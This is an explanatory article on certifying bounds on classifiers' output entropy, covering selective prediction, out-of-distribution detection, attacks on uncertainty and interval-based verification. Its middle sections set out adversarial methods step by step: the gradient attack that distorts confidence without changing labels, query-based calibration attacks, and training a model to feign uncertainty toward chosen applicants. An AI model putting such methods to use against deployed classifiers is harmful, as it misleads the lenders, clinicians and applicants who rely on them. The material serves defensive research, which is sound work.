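# Certifying the output entropy of classifiers: what guarantees on predictive uncertainty can and cannot provide

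## What does a classifier's output entropy measure, and who relies on it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one class on a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they output a probability for every class along with the label. Output entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and largest when every class is equally probable. Engineers treat it as a measure of the model's uncertainty, chiefly to decide when a system should withhold an answer or mark an input as unfamiliar. Small changes to an input can change the entropy a lot, so researchers look for certificates, which are proofs that the entropy stays within stated limits.

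The calculation has two steps. For an input x, the network's last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit, written z₁ to z_K when there are K classes. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the model's confidence, and the class that has it is the predicted label. Entropy uses all K probabilities:

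H(x) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats and ranges from 0 to ln K, where K is the number of classes. A handwritten-digit classifier has ten classes, so its maximum entropy is ln 10, or about 2.303 nats.

| Prediction over ten classes | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine | 0.99 | 0.078 |
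| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 on one class, 0.5 spread evenly over the other nine | 0.5 | 1.792 |
| 0.1 on every class | 0.1 | 2.303 |

In the near-certain case, the favoured class contributes only 0.010 nats (0.99 times 0.01005). The other nine classes, with probabilities of about 0.0011 each, contribute 0.068 nats in total. This requires the leading logit to be about 6.8 above the rest. An even split between two classes gives exactly ln 2 nats. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a real network can only approximate this split, but the difference can be negligible.

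The two middle rows show why people use entropy even though confidence is simpler. Both predictions have a confidence of 0.5, but one amounts to "a 4 or a 9" and the other to "perhaps a 4, otherwise anything". The second has more than twice the entropy of the first.

Entropy mixes noise in the labels with uncertainty about the model itself, as Raina and Schmah (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. A smudged digit that people would disagree about and an image unlike anything in the training data can therefore have the same entropy. Because entropy is computed from the model's output alone, it also can't show whether the probabilities match how often the model is right, which is called calibration.

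### Abstaining and flagging

Output entropy can serve as the uncertainty score in selective prediction, where a classifier answers only when that score is low enough. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) writes the rule with a score g(x) and a threshold τ: return the label if g(x) ≤ τ, and otherwise abstain and leave the case to a person or a stronger model. The idea goes back to Chow, who in 1957 assigned a loss of one unit to a wrong answer and a fixed loss to abstaining. Expected loss is then lowest if the classifier answers whenever the probability of the most likely class is above a cutoff, which depends partly on the loss for abstaining. The performance of such a system is described by its acceptance rate, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers the acceptance rate and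 is meant to lower the selective risk as well.

In breast cancer screening, a classifier's uncertainty can be used to choose which exams radiologists read. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed letting software decide the exams it assessed with high certainty and referring the rest to a radiologist. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that used entropy to sort exams. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues set thresholds on half of 41,469 past screening exams and tested them on the other half. For each exam, the model gave a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty, defined as the entropy of that probability in the most suspicious region. The model decided whether to recall the woman when the entropy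 was low, and two radiologists read the scan when it was high.

The model alone would have handled 38% of exams. Rates of cancer detection (6.6 per thousand against 6.7) and recall (23.6 per thousand against 23.9) would have been about the same as with ordinary double reading. The model also ranked exams better when its predictions were certain, with an area under the curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) of 0.96 for those exams and 0.87 for the others. These results are retrospective, and no patient's care depended on them.

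Two cases from the study show why the threshold matters. A 67-year-old woman had a cancer that the model alone would have classified as normal, but her scan's entropy was 0.86 on the study's scale, high enough to send it to the radiologists. A 52-year-old woman had an early cancer that the model also scored as normal, with an entropy of 0.57. That was low enough to count as certain, so no radiologist would have looked at her scan. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid scheme would have missed because the model was confidently wrong. If something in the 67-year-old's image had lowered its entropy below the threshold, the scheme would have missed her cancer too.

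The other common use is to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the classifier was trained to label. A digit classifier shown a picture of a shoe must still divide its probability among ten digits, and users hope it will do so almost evenly, which gives high entropy. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set the pattern for this work by showing that the largest softmax probability tends to be lower for misclassified and OOD inputs than for correctly classified ones. An entropy test instead flags inputs whose entropy exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold using only in-distribution data. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026), for example, sets it so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, and measures failure by the share of OOD inputs that also pass.

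How well this works varies a great deal. Raina and Schmah trained an ordinary network on 5,000 handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. A threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the clothes also flagged 71% of the real digits. The share of digits flagged fell to 21% when they averaged the predictions of 500 networks sampled from a Bayesian model, which keeps a distribution over possible weights instead of a single set.

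Entropy looks better suited to abstaining on likely errors than to flagging out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detection scores across two network families and four image datasets. Simple scores computed from the predicted probabilities, as entropy is, did best at detecting misclassified inputs. For OOD inputs, most of the leading scores used the network's logits or internal features. A guarantee on entropy doesn't remove this weakness, because it can only preserve the separation that entropy already provides.

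### Perturbation sets and attacks

A threshold treats the entropy of an input as a fixed fact about it. In practice a little sensor noise can shift the value, and so can a person who wants it shifted. To say anything exact about this, researchers first fix a perturbation set, the collection of changed inputs that a claim is meant to cover. It usually contains every point within a distance ε of the original:

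B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), lists three in regular use. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel. For an input with just two numbers, the inputs within a fixed distance form a diamond under ℓ₁, a circle under ℓ₂ and a square under ℓ∞.

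The choice of norm determines which changes to an image a budget allows. For a 28-by-28 image with brightness from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 allows an easily visible change of 0.5 to one pixel, or a faint change of about 0.018 to all 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.018 also allows the faint change, but it rules out the one-pixel change.

An attack searches the perturbation set for a point that corrupts the classifier's output. Most of the research concerns attacks that change the label, but *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) presented one that damages only the uncertainty estimates and leaves every predicted label unchanged. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, sorted such attacks by direction. An overconfidence attack minimizes the uncertainty so that a wrong answer or an unfamiliar input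 is not flagged. An underconfidence attack maximizes it. In a hospital, that would make doctors review a large number of scans that never needed a second look, and they might eventually ignore the software altogether.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested attacks that raise entropy and attacks that lower it. They trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and used images of the letters A to J as unfamiliar data. On clean images, entropy was low for the digits and higher for the letters. Changes within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits so much that it was almost useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but changes within the same distance still nearly closed the gap between letters and digits.

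They then mixed digits and letters in equal numbers, kept only the images with the lowest entropy, and measured accuracy on those. Without an attack, accuracy was high because the filter kept mostly digits. Under attack, it fell sharply wherever they set the cutoff. The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the attacker knew everything about it, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems. They do show that a filter can work well on clean data and fail on inputs that differ from it very slightly.

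### From attacks to certificates

A successful attack proves that a bad point exists by finding one, but we can conclude very little from a failed attack, because a better search might still succeed. Li and colleagues note that many defences built to withstand known attacks later failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

A certificate is a proof that the perturbation set contains no bad point. The proof has to cover all the points at once because there are too many to check one by one. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image could only keep its brightness or move one step up or down, the set would hold 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. Methods range from fast interval arithmetic to exhaustive search. Some rely on random sampling, so their proofs hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

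An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum entropy over a set of inputs, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose an attack pushes the entropy of some letter down to 0.9 nats, while a certificate proves that it cannot fall below 0.6. The true minimum then lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and better attacks or proofs can narrow that range. If the system flags everything above 0.5 nats, the letter will be flagged wherever the minimum lies. If it flags only what is above 0.7, nobody yet knows whether the letter can be altered to avoid being flagged.

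*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, defines a proof method as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A bound is vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out. For example, it is vacuous to prove that the entropy of a ten-class prediction lies between 0 and 2.303 nats. A certificate must be sound, but verifiers usually give up completeness because complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Vacuous bounds are also a common problem, and Li and colleagues report that on networks trained in the ordinary way, verifiers tend either to return them or to run for a very long time.

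### The two directions of bound

For entropy, a certificate can point either way. A lower entropy bound is a number L with

H(x′) ≥ L for every x′ in B(x).

In words, no allowed change to the input can push the model into more confidence than L permits. An upper entropy bound is a number U with

H(x′) ≤ U for every x′ in B(x),

so no allowed change can push the model into more doubt than U. The original input belongs to its own perturbation set, which means its entropy always lies between L and U. A lower bound is the answer to an overconfidence attack, and an upper bound is the answer to an underconfidence attack.

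Combined with a threshold, the bounds can guarantee what a system will do. Suppose a digit reader abstains when the entropy exceeds 0.5 nats and passes the input to a person. A clear digit with an entropy of 0.08 and an upper bound of 0.31 will get an answer for every input in the set. A letter with an entropy of 1.9 and a lower bound of 0.7 will always go to a person. If an input has a lower bound of 0.2 and an upper bound of 1.4, the decision may change within the set, or it may be stable and the bounds too loose to prove it.

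An upper bound on entropy is useful for a routine scan, where the worry is needless doubt, while an unfamiliar input calls for a lower bound because the danger is false confidence. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) addressed false confidence early, with a method for certifying that networks with random components robustly detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

Other guarantees cover the label and the uncertainty together. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, compute two distances around an input for a classifier that may abstain. Within the first, the classifier keeps its label and stays confident. Within the second, which is at least as large, it either keeps its label or abstains, so no change within this distance can make it confidently predict a different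 class.

Däubener and colleagues point out that a classifier can make the larger distance as big as it likes by abstaining on everything, but this reduces the smaller distance and the classifier's accuracy. Lower bounds on entropy can be met in a similarly unhelpful way. A useless network that always gives each digit a probability of 0.1 has a certified minimum entropy of 2.303 nats at every input.

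## Why is it not enough to certify the predicted label?

Most certificates for classifiers prove only that the predicted class stays the same for every input in the perturbation set. This guarantees that the same logit stays the largest, but not that it stays much larger than the others. Entropy depends on how much larger it is, so a model can keep its certified label while its entropy varies across almost the whole possible range.

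| Prediction over ten classes | Lead of the top logit | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.991 on one class, 0.001 on each of the other nine | 6.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.109 on one class, 0.099 on each of the other nine | 0.10 | 2.30 |

If the favoured class is the same, both predictions give the same label. A system that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats would answer in the first case and abstain in the second. A label certificate allows both cases to occur within one perturbation set.

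Some verifiers prove that the top logit keeps a minimum lead, which puts an upper bound on entropy. With ten classes, a lead of at least 5 over every other logit keeps the entropy below 0.35 nats. But a minimum lead puts no positive lower bound on entropy, so the model can still become arbitrarily confident.

Entropy certificates don't generally guarantee a constant label either, because entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. A prediction of 0.991 for "4" has the same entropy as a prediction of 0.991 for "9" if the remaining probability is split the same way. However, if the network's outputs are continuous, an upper entropy bound below ln 2 (0.693 nats) over the whole perturbation set does prove that the label is constant. For the label to change as the input changes gradually, the network must pass a point where two classes tie for the highest probability. Neither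 class can have more than half the probability there, so the entropy is at least ln 2. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the label is constant, and neither does any lower bound on its own.

### Who gains from false confidence and false doubt?

False confidence lets a wrong answer or an unfamiliar input past the threshold. Ledda and colleagues give the example of software that counts the people in a crowd from surveillance video and attaches an uncertainty to each count. In bad light the count may be much too low, but the uncertainty should be high, so police officers would disregard the count. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty, the officers may trust the count.

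Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe a lender that grants loans only where its model is most confident of repayment. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The predicted labels don't change, so a lender that monitors only accuracy would not detect the attack.

Falsely high uncertainty makes the system abstain when it had a good answer. This creates work for the people who review those cases and delays anyone waiting for a decision. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) suggests another motive for an attacker. Companies that monitor calibration may withdraw a model whose figures look abnormal, so an attacker could force it out of service by altering only its confidence.

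Lower bounds on entropy can rule out false confidence and upper bounds can rule out false doubt, but only when a change to the input causes them. Some people who gain from false doubt can cause it without changing the input.

In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider a dishonest lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. They show that the lender can train its model to be uncertain about these applicants while still predicting the right label. During training, the model learns to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, with a small extra share for the correct one. With ten classes and an extra share of 0.01, the target is the 0.109 prediction in the table above. An entropy certificate would not protect these applicants, because it would only confirm that the model's uncertainty is stable.

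For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover tampering with training data. *Confidential Guardian* cites a 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned data made many inputs trigger a costly fallback, such as human review. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) used altered data to raise or lower the uncertainty of a Bayesian regression model.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

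*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack aimed at the uncertainty measure itself. Their method is simple:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the confidence.
2. If the model's label is right, shift every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If the label is wrong, shift every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
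3. If the shift changes the label, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, leave the image as it was.

The attack leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers the network's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the damage by the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. For ResNet50, whose accuracy was 76.01% throughout, this average was 7.0% on clean images. With ε = 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it rose to 55.5% when the attacker knew the network, and to 43.7% when the attacker could only query the network for labels and had to compute gradients on ten substitute models.

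For EfficientNetB0, another of the networks, the average rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. The network mislabels 22.33% of the images, and the worst possible average at that error rate is 55.8%, which would require it to be more confident in every error than in any correct answer. If a user had kept only the most confident fifth of its answers, almost all of them would have been wrong.

The attack worked on entropy as well. Galil and El-Yaniv ran MobileNetV2 on each image 30 times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and used the entropy of the averaged prediction as the uncertainty score. At ε = 0.005, the average selective risk rose from 9.4% to 58.8%. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained ResNet50 networks helped against smaller changes, but at ε = 0.005 the average selective risk still reached 51.1%.

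An ordinary image file has 255 brightness steps, so a shift of 0.005 is slightly more than one step. The damage also reported from shifts a tenth as large matters only if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network, because saving the picture as an ordinary file would round those shifts away.

The attacker also needs to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv reply that another accurate model could provide a good guess, and that some attackers won't care. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans can raise its model's confidence in every approval.

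The attack that Obadinma, Zhu and Guo describe in *Calibration Attacks* (2024) needs no access to the network's internals. It makes trial changes to an image and uses the network's output to keep those that move the confidence in the desired direction. On a ResNet-50 that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, it cut the average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5% with about 74 queries per image, or raised it to 99.6% with about 16. Accuracy stayed at 88.1%.

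These figures are for confidence, but a change this large must also change the entropy. With 100 classes, a prediction with confidence 0.916 has an entropy of at most 0.67 nats, and one with confidence 0.465 has an entropy of at least 0.90 nats.

Attacks lowered confidence more easily than they raised it. Starting from images with a confidence of about 90%, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower it by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. Arce and colleagues found the same imbalance when they attacked entropy in a Bayesian network. The softmax function may partly explain this. With two classes, the gap between the logits must grow by 2.4 to move confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, but shrink by only 0.8 to move it from 0.90 to 0.80.

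Attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its predicted label are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector that Obadinma and colleagues tested separated clean images from ordinary attacked images perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.00. For images altered to raise confidence without changing the label, its AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

Emde and colleagues generalized the method of Galil and El-Yaniv. Their attack looks for the altered input x′ that maximizes

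η × (−ln p_ω(x′))

while keeping the label fixed. Here ω is either the true class or the predicted class, and p_ω is its probability. Setting η to +1 lowers that probability, and setting it to −1 raises it, which gives four variants. They measured the result by calibration error: they sorted predictions into groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps. The table gives their results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, where no pixel moved by more than 2/255. The right-hand column is for a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images.

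| Attack, with the label unchanged | Calibration error, standard training (%) | Calibration error, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the probability of the true class | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the probability of the true class | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the probability of the predicted class | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the probability of the predicted class | 23.72 | 0.91 |

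Lowering the probability of the true class does the most harm to the standard network because it reduces confidence in correct answers and usually increases confidence in wrong ones.

Adversarial training limited the damage, although the network was less well calibrated before the attack. Emde and colleagues single out the rise from 9.03% to 13.54% as evidence that the problem remains. The calibration error of 0.91% is arguably more worrying. The network seems to have been underconfident, so an attack that raised its confidence everywhere brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. A team that monitored only calibration error would have mistaken the attack for an improvement, even though the network had also become more confident in its wrong answers.

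Entropy does not reliably expose attacks on the label, although one might expect it to be high when an input is pushed just over a decision boundary. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. On most of 16 datasets, attacks that reduced CLIP's accuracy also reduced its entropy.

### Why defences that pass tests leave the question open

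Researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses through training, with mixed results. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNetB0 that had undergone a form of adversarial training. At ε = 0.0005, its average selective risk rose to 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. At ε = 0.005, its risk was slightly higher than the ordinary version's, at 57.0% compared with 55.3%.

More recent results are similarly uneven. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model was less accurate than an undefended one at every strength of one attack. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) examined evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence for each class, so that a low total can indicate uncertainty. Adversarial training of these networks depended heavily on one setting and could become ineffective. In *Robustness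 Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several training methods made predicted labels harder to change but left the models worse at ranking their own answers by uncertainty. They proposed an evidential method that trains against attacks on the evidence itself, which did better in their tests.

The defence that did best overall in tests by Obadinma and colleagues has a drawback for systems that abstain when confidence falls below a threshold. It moves low confidence scores into a higher range, on the assumption that an accurate model is usually right and so most of its low scores are unwarranted. On their 100-class ResNet-50, the calibration error after an attack was 0.218 with this defence and 0.643 with a standard recalibration method. But if the threshold stays the same, the system could give wrong answers that it would otherwise have withheld.

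A defence that passes every test may have been tested only against weak attacks. Ledda and colleagues describe how one group used the variance of a network's predictions under Monte Carlo dropout to detect attacked images, catching 96% of them and wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. Another group then designed an attack that also lowered the variance. It evaded the defence 98% of the time, although it needed large changes to the images.

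Sournac and colleagues mention gradient masking as a second cause of overrated defences. Many attacks use the gradient to search for adversarial inputs. If the network's output is almost flat around an input, the gradient provides little guidance, and these attacks can fail even when an adversarial input is nearby.

Entropy is prone to this because of its own shape. Its slope with respect to a logit zₖ is

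∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (ln pₖ + H)

The slope for the leading class is about −0.06 in the 0.991 prediction and −0.01 in the 0.109 prediction, but about −0.55 when the leading class has half the probability and nine others share the rest. It is zero for a perfectly uniform prediction. Entropy is therefore flattest when the prediction is either very confident or very uncertain, which is also when a guarantee is most useful. An attack that tries to lower the entropy of an unfamiliar image starts where the slope is almost zero, so its failure is weak evidence that the image is safe.

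Attackers can avoid the problem by optimizing a different quantity. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked MobileNetV2 through the confidence of a single run instead of the entropy of 30 runs, the average selective risk rose from 58.8% to 62.3%. Testing only the entropy attack would therefore have underestimated the damage.

Certificates avoid this problem, as Däubener and colleagues point out, because they hold however strong later attacks become.

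### Are such attackers too rare to matter?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks in experiments. A sceptic can fairly object that real attackers have little reason to make tiny, carefully computed changes to an input. A dishonest borrower can forge a payslip, and someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or add a border. None of these changes is small in norm, so an entropy certificate wouldn't cover them. Computing the best small change also takes skill and some access to the model or a good substitute.

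The attacker may be the person who supplies the input. Arce and colleagues simulate a winery that reports chemical measurements to a rating agency, whose Bayesian network predicts the wine's quality. The winery can misreport each figure by an amount too small for routine checks to catch. A total change of 0.5 in ℓ₂ distance raised the wine's estimated value from about 1.4 to the winery's target of 3. In another test, a change of 0.7 raised the predicted chance of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9. The network predicts a number rather than a class, but a loan applicant or an insurance claimant would be in much the same position.

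The winery didn't need to know everything about the model. An attack computed on a network with a different architecture worked almost as well as one computed on the agency's own network. An attack computed with only a third of the training data was weaker, missing the target value by 0.73 on average, but it still moved the estimate most of the way there. The low query counts that Obadinma and colleagues report also suggest that an attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the model, at least when the system outputs its confidence and allows repeated attempts.

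A certificate holds for every point in the perturbation set, so it also covers accidental changes to the input, such as sensor noise. But an engineer who is worried only about noise has less need for a certificate, because random noise very rarely lands on the worst point in the set. The engineer can learn most of what matters by adding realistic noise to test images and measuring how much the entropy changes.

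The objection is therefore stronger for some systems than for others. In the Dutch breast-screening study, scans came from a clinic's own machines, and it is hard to see who would have both the motive and the ability to alter the pixels. A lender that accepts figures from applicants is much more exposed, because the applicants gain from the model's mistakes.

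## How can entropy be bounded over every small change to an input?

A program called a verifier can compute an entropy certificate without random sampling in three steps. It uses the allowed range of each pixel to bound the logits, uses those bounds to bound the class probabilities, and then finds the lowest and highest entropy that such probabilities allow. To keep the certificate sound, the verifier may overestimate but must never underestimate how far the network's outputs can move at each step.

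### Limits on the logits

The simplest method for the first step is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. A small invented network with two inputs, two hidden units and three classes shows how it works:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, a₁) and h₂ = max(0, a₂)

z₁ = 2h₁ + h₂, z₂ = 2h₁ − h₂ and z₃ = h₁

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, a), is often applied between the layers of a network. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.4) and each number may change by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1).

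A weighted sum is largest when every term with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every term with a negative weight is at its lower limit. If W⁺ holds a layer's positive weights, W⁻ its negative weights and b its constants, the new limits are

upper′ = W⁺ · upper + W⁻ · lower + b

lower′ = W⁺ · lower + W⁻ · upper + b

A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

| Quantity | Value at the original input | IBP limits |
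|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| a₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| z₁ | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| z₂ | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| z₃ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |

IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its limits are loose. The true maximum of the logit z₁ is 2.3, below the IBP limit of 2.5. Reaching 2.5 would require h₁ and h₂ to be at their largest together, but h₁ is largest when x₂ is 0.5 and h₂ is largest when x₂ is 0.3. IBP keeps only the two limits for each unit, which don't capture how both units depend on the same input. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer.

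Verifiers such as CROWN reduce the error with linear relaxation. They carry a linear function of the inputs through the network in place of bare numbers, so shared inputs can cancel. The only difficulty is a ReLU whose input may fall on either side of zero, as a₂ does here. The verifier encloses such a ReLU between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of its graph, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.75a₂ + 0.075. Since a₁ is always positive, h₁ equals a₁, and so

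z₁ ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂) + 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 = 2.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 0.075

The right-hand side is at most 2.35, which is much closer to the truth than 2.5.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem. If a₂ is positive, z₁ equals 3x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.3. If a₂ is negative or zero, z₁ equals 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most 2.2. The maximum is therefore exactly 2.3. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) first used interval arithmetic to find the ReLUs that never switch. They gave each of the other ReLUs a yes-or-no variable to represent its two cases, then used a standard optimization program to solve the resulting problem.

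The toy network has one undecided ReLU and therefore two cases, but a network with 100 undecided ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A good verifier can rule out large groups of cases at once, but probably no method can always avoid this growth, because a ReLU network can implement a logic circuit. When a and b are each 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b", 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) computes "a or b", and 1 − a computes "not a". A network can therefore be built whose output reaches 1 only if some setting of its inputs satisfies a given logical formula. Finding the exact maximum of that output would decide whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying logits is NP-complete, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*.

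### From logits to probabilities

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, but separate limits on each logit also include shifts common to all of them, which leave the probabilities unchanged. In the toy network, z₁ and z₂ both contain 2h₁. Their separate limits allow z₁ − z₂ to range from −0.8 to 1.4, but 2h₁ cancels in the subtraction, leaving 2h₂, which lies between 0 and 0.6.

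Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use this cancellation to limit a classifier's confidence. They subtract the last layer's weights for one class from those for another, and only then apply the interval rule. This gives a number D for each ordered pair of classes k and j, with zₖ − zⱼ ≤ Dₖⱼ at every point of the perturbation set. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(zₖ) shows why such numbers are enough:

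pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ))

where the sum runs over every class j other than k. The probability of class k is highest when its lead over each rival is as large as possible, so

pₖ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Dₖⱼ))

The largest of these limits over all classes is an upper bound on confidence. Wei and colleagues also give the matching lower limit, which replaces each exp(−Dₖⱼ) with exp(Dⱼₖ).

| Class | Probability at the original input | Certified limits |
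|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.401 to 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.286 to 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.124 to 0.222 |

The toy network's confidence therefore never exceeds 0.557. Subtracting the separate logit limits would have given a looser upper bound of 0.708. The true maximum is 0.541, at the input (0.6, 0.3).

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the method to one of their networks, which sorts pictures into ten classes, none of which is chimpanzees. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, they proved that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the probability of any class to 22.7%. A completely uncertain network would give each class 10%. They had trained the network to make the proven bound small.

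Cheng and colleagues point out that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its logit is higher by at least ln α. A verifier can therefore check any claim about the ratio of two probabilities from the logits alone, without computing the softmax or losing precision. Entropy depends on all the probabilities together, so bounding it takes another step.

### From probabilities to entropy

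Suppose a verifier has proved these limits for a classifier with three classes:

0.5 ≤ p₁ ≤ 0.7, 0.2 ≤ p₂ ≤ 0.4 and 0.05 ≤ p₃ ≤ 0.2

The quickest way to bound the entropy is to bound each term −pₖ ln pₖ separately and add the results. This gives a range of 0.721 to 1.036 nats, which is valid but slightly too wide because bounding the terms separately doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1.

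The exact range follows from the concavity of entropy, which means that the entropy of the average of two predictions is at least the average of their entropies. Moving a little probability from a more probable class to a less probable one therefore raises the entropy. At the maximum, no such move is possible, so all the classes that aren't at one of their limits must have the same probability, c. The verifier gives c to every class whose limits allow it, gives every other class the limit nearer to c, and adjusts c until the probabilities sum to 1. Here c is 0.3, which class 2 takes. Class 1 stays at its lower limit of 0.5 and class 3 at its upper limit of 0.2, so the maximum entropy is 1.030 nats.

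This calculation stays fast as the number of classes grows. Xiang, Kosheleva and colleagues, in *Estimating Information Amount under Interval Uncertainty*, give an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of classes. A follow-up, *Computing Population Variance and Entropy under Interval Uncertainty*, gives one whose running time grows in proportion to it. Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, show that the maximum entropy remains tractable for many sets of probabilities that limit groups of classes as well as individual ones, for example by requiring "4" and "9" to have a combined probability of at least 0.8.

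If two classes both have probabilities strictly between their limits, moving probability from the smaller to the larger lowers the entropy, and this can continue until one of them reaches a limit. The minimum therefore occurs where at most one class is strictly between its limits. The points that meet this condition are the corners of the feasible set, and this example has six.

| Corner (p₁, p₂, p₃) | Entropy (nats) |
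|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.746 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.802 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.845 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.943 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.950 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.030 |

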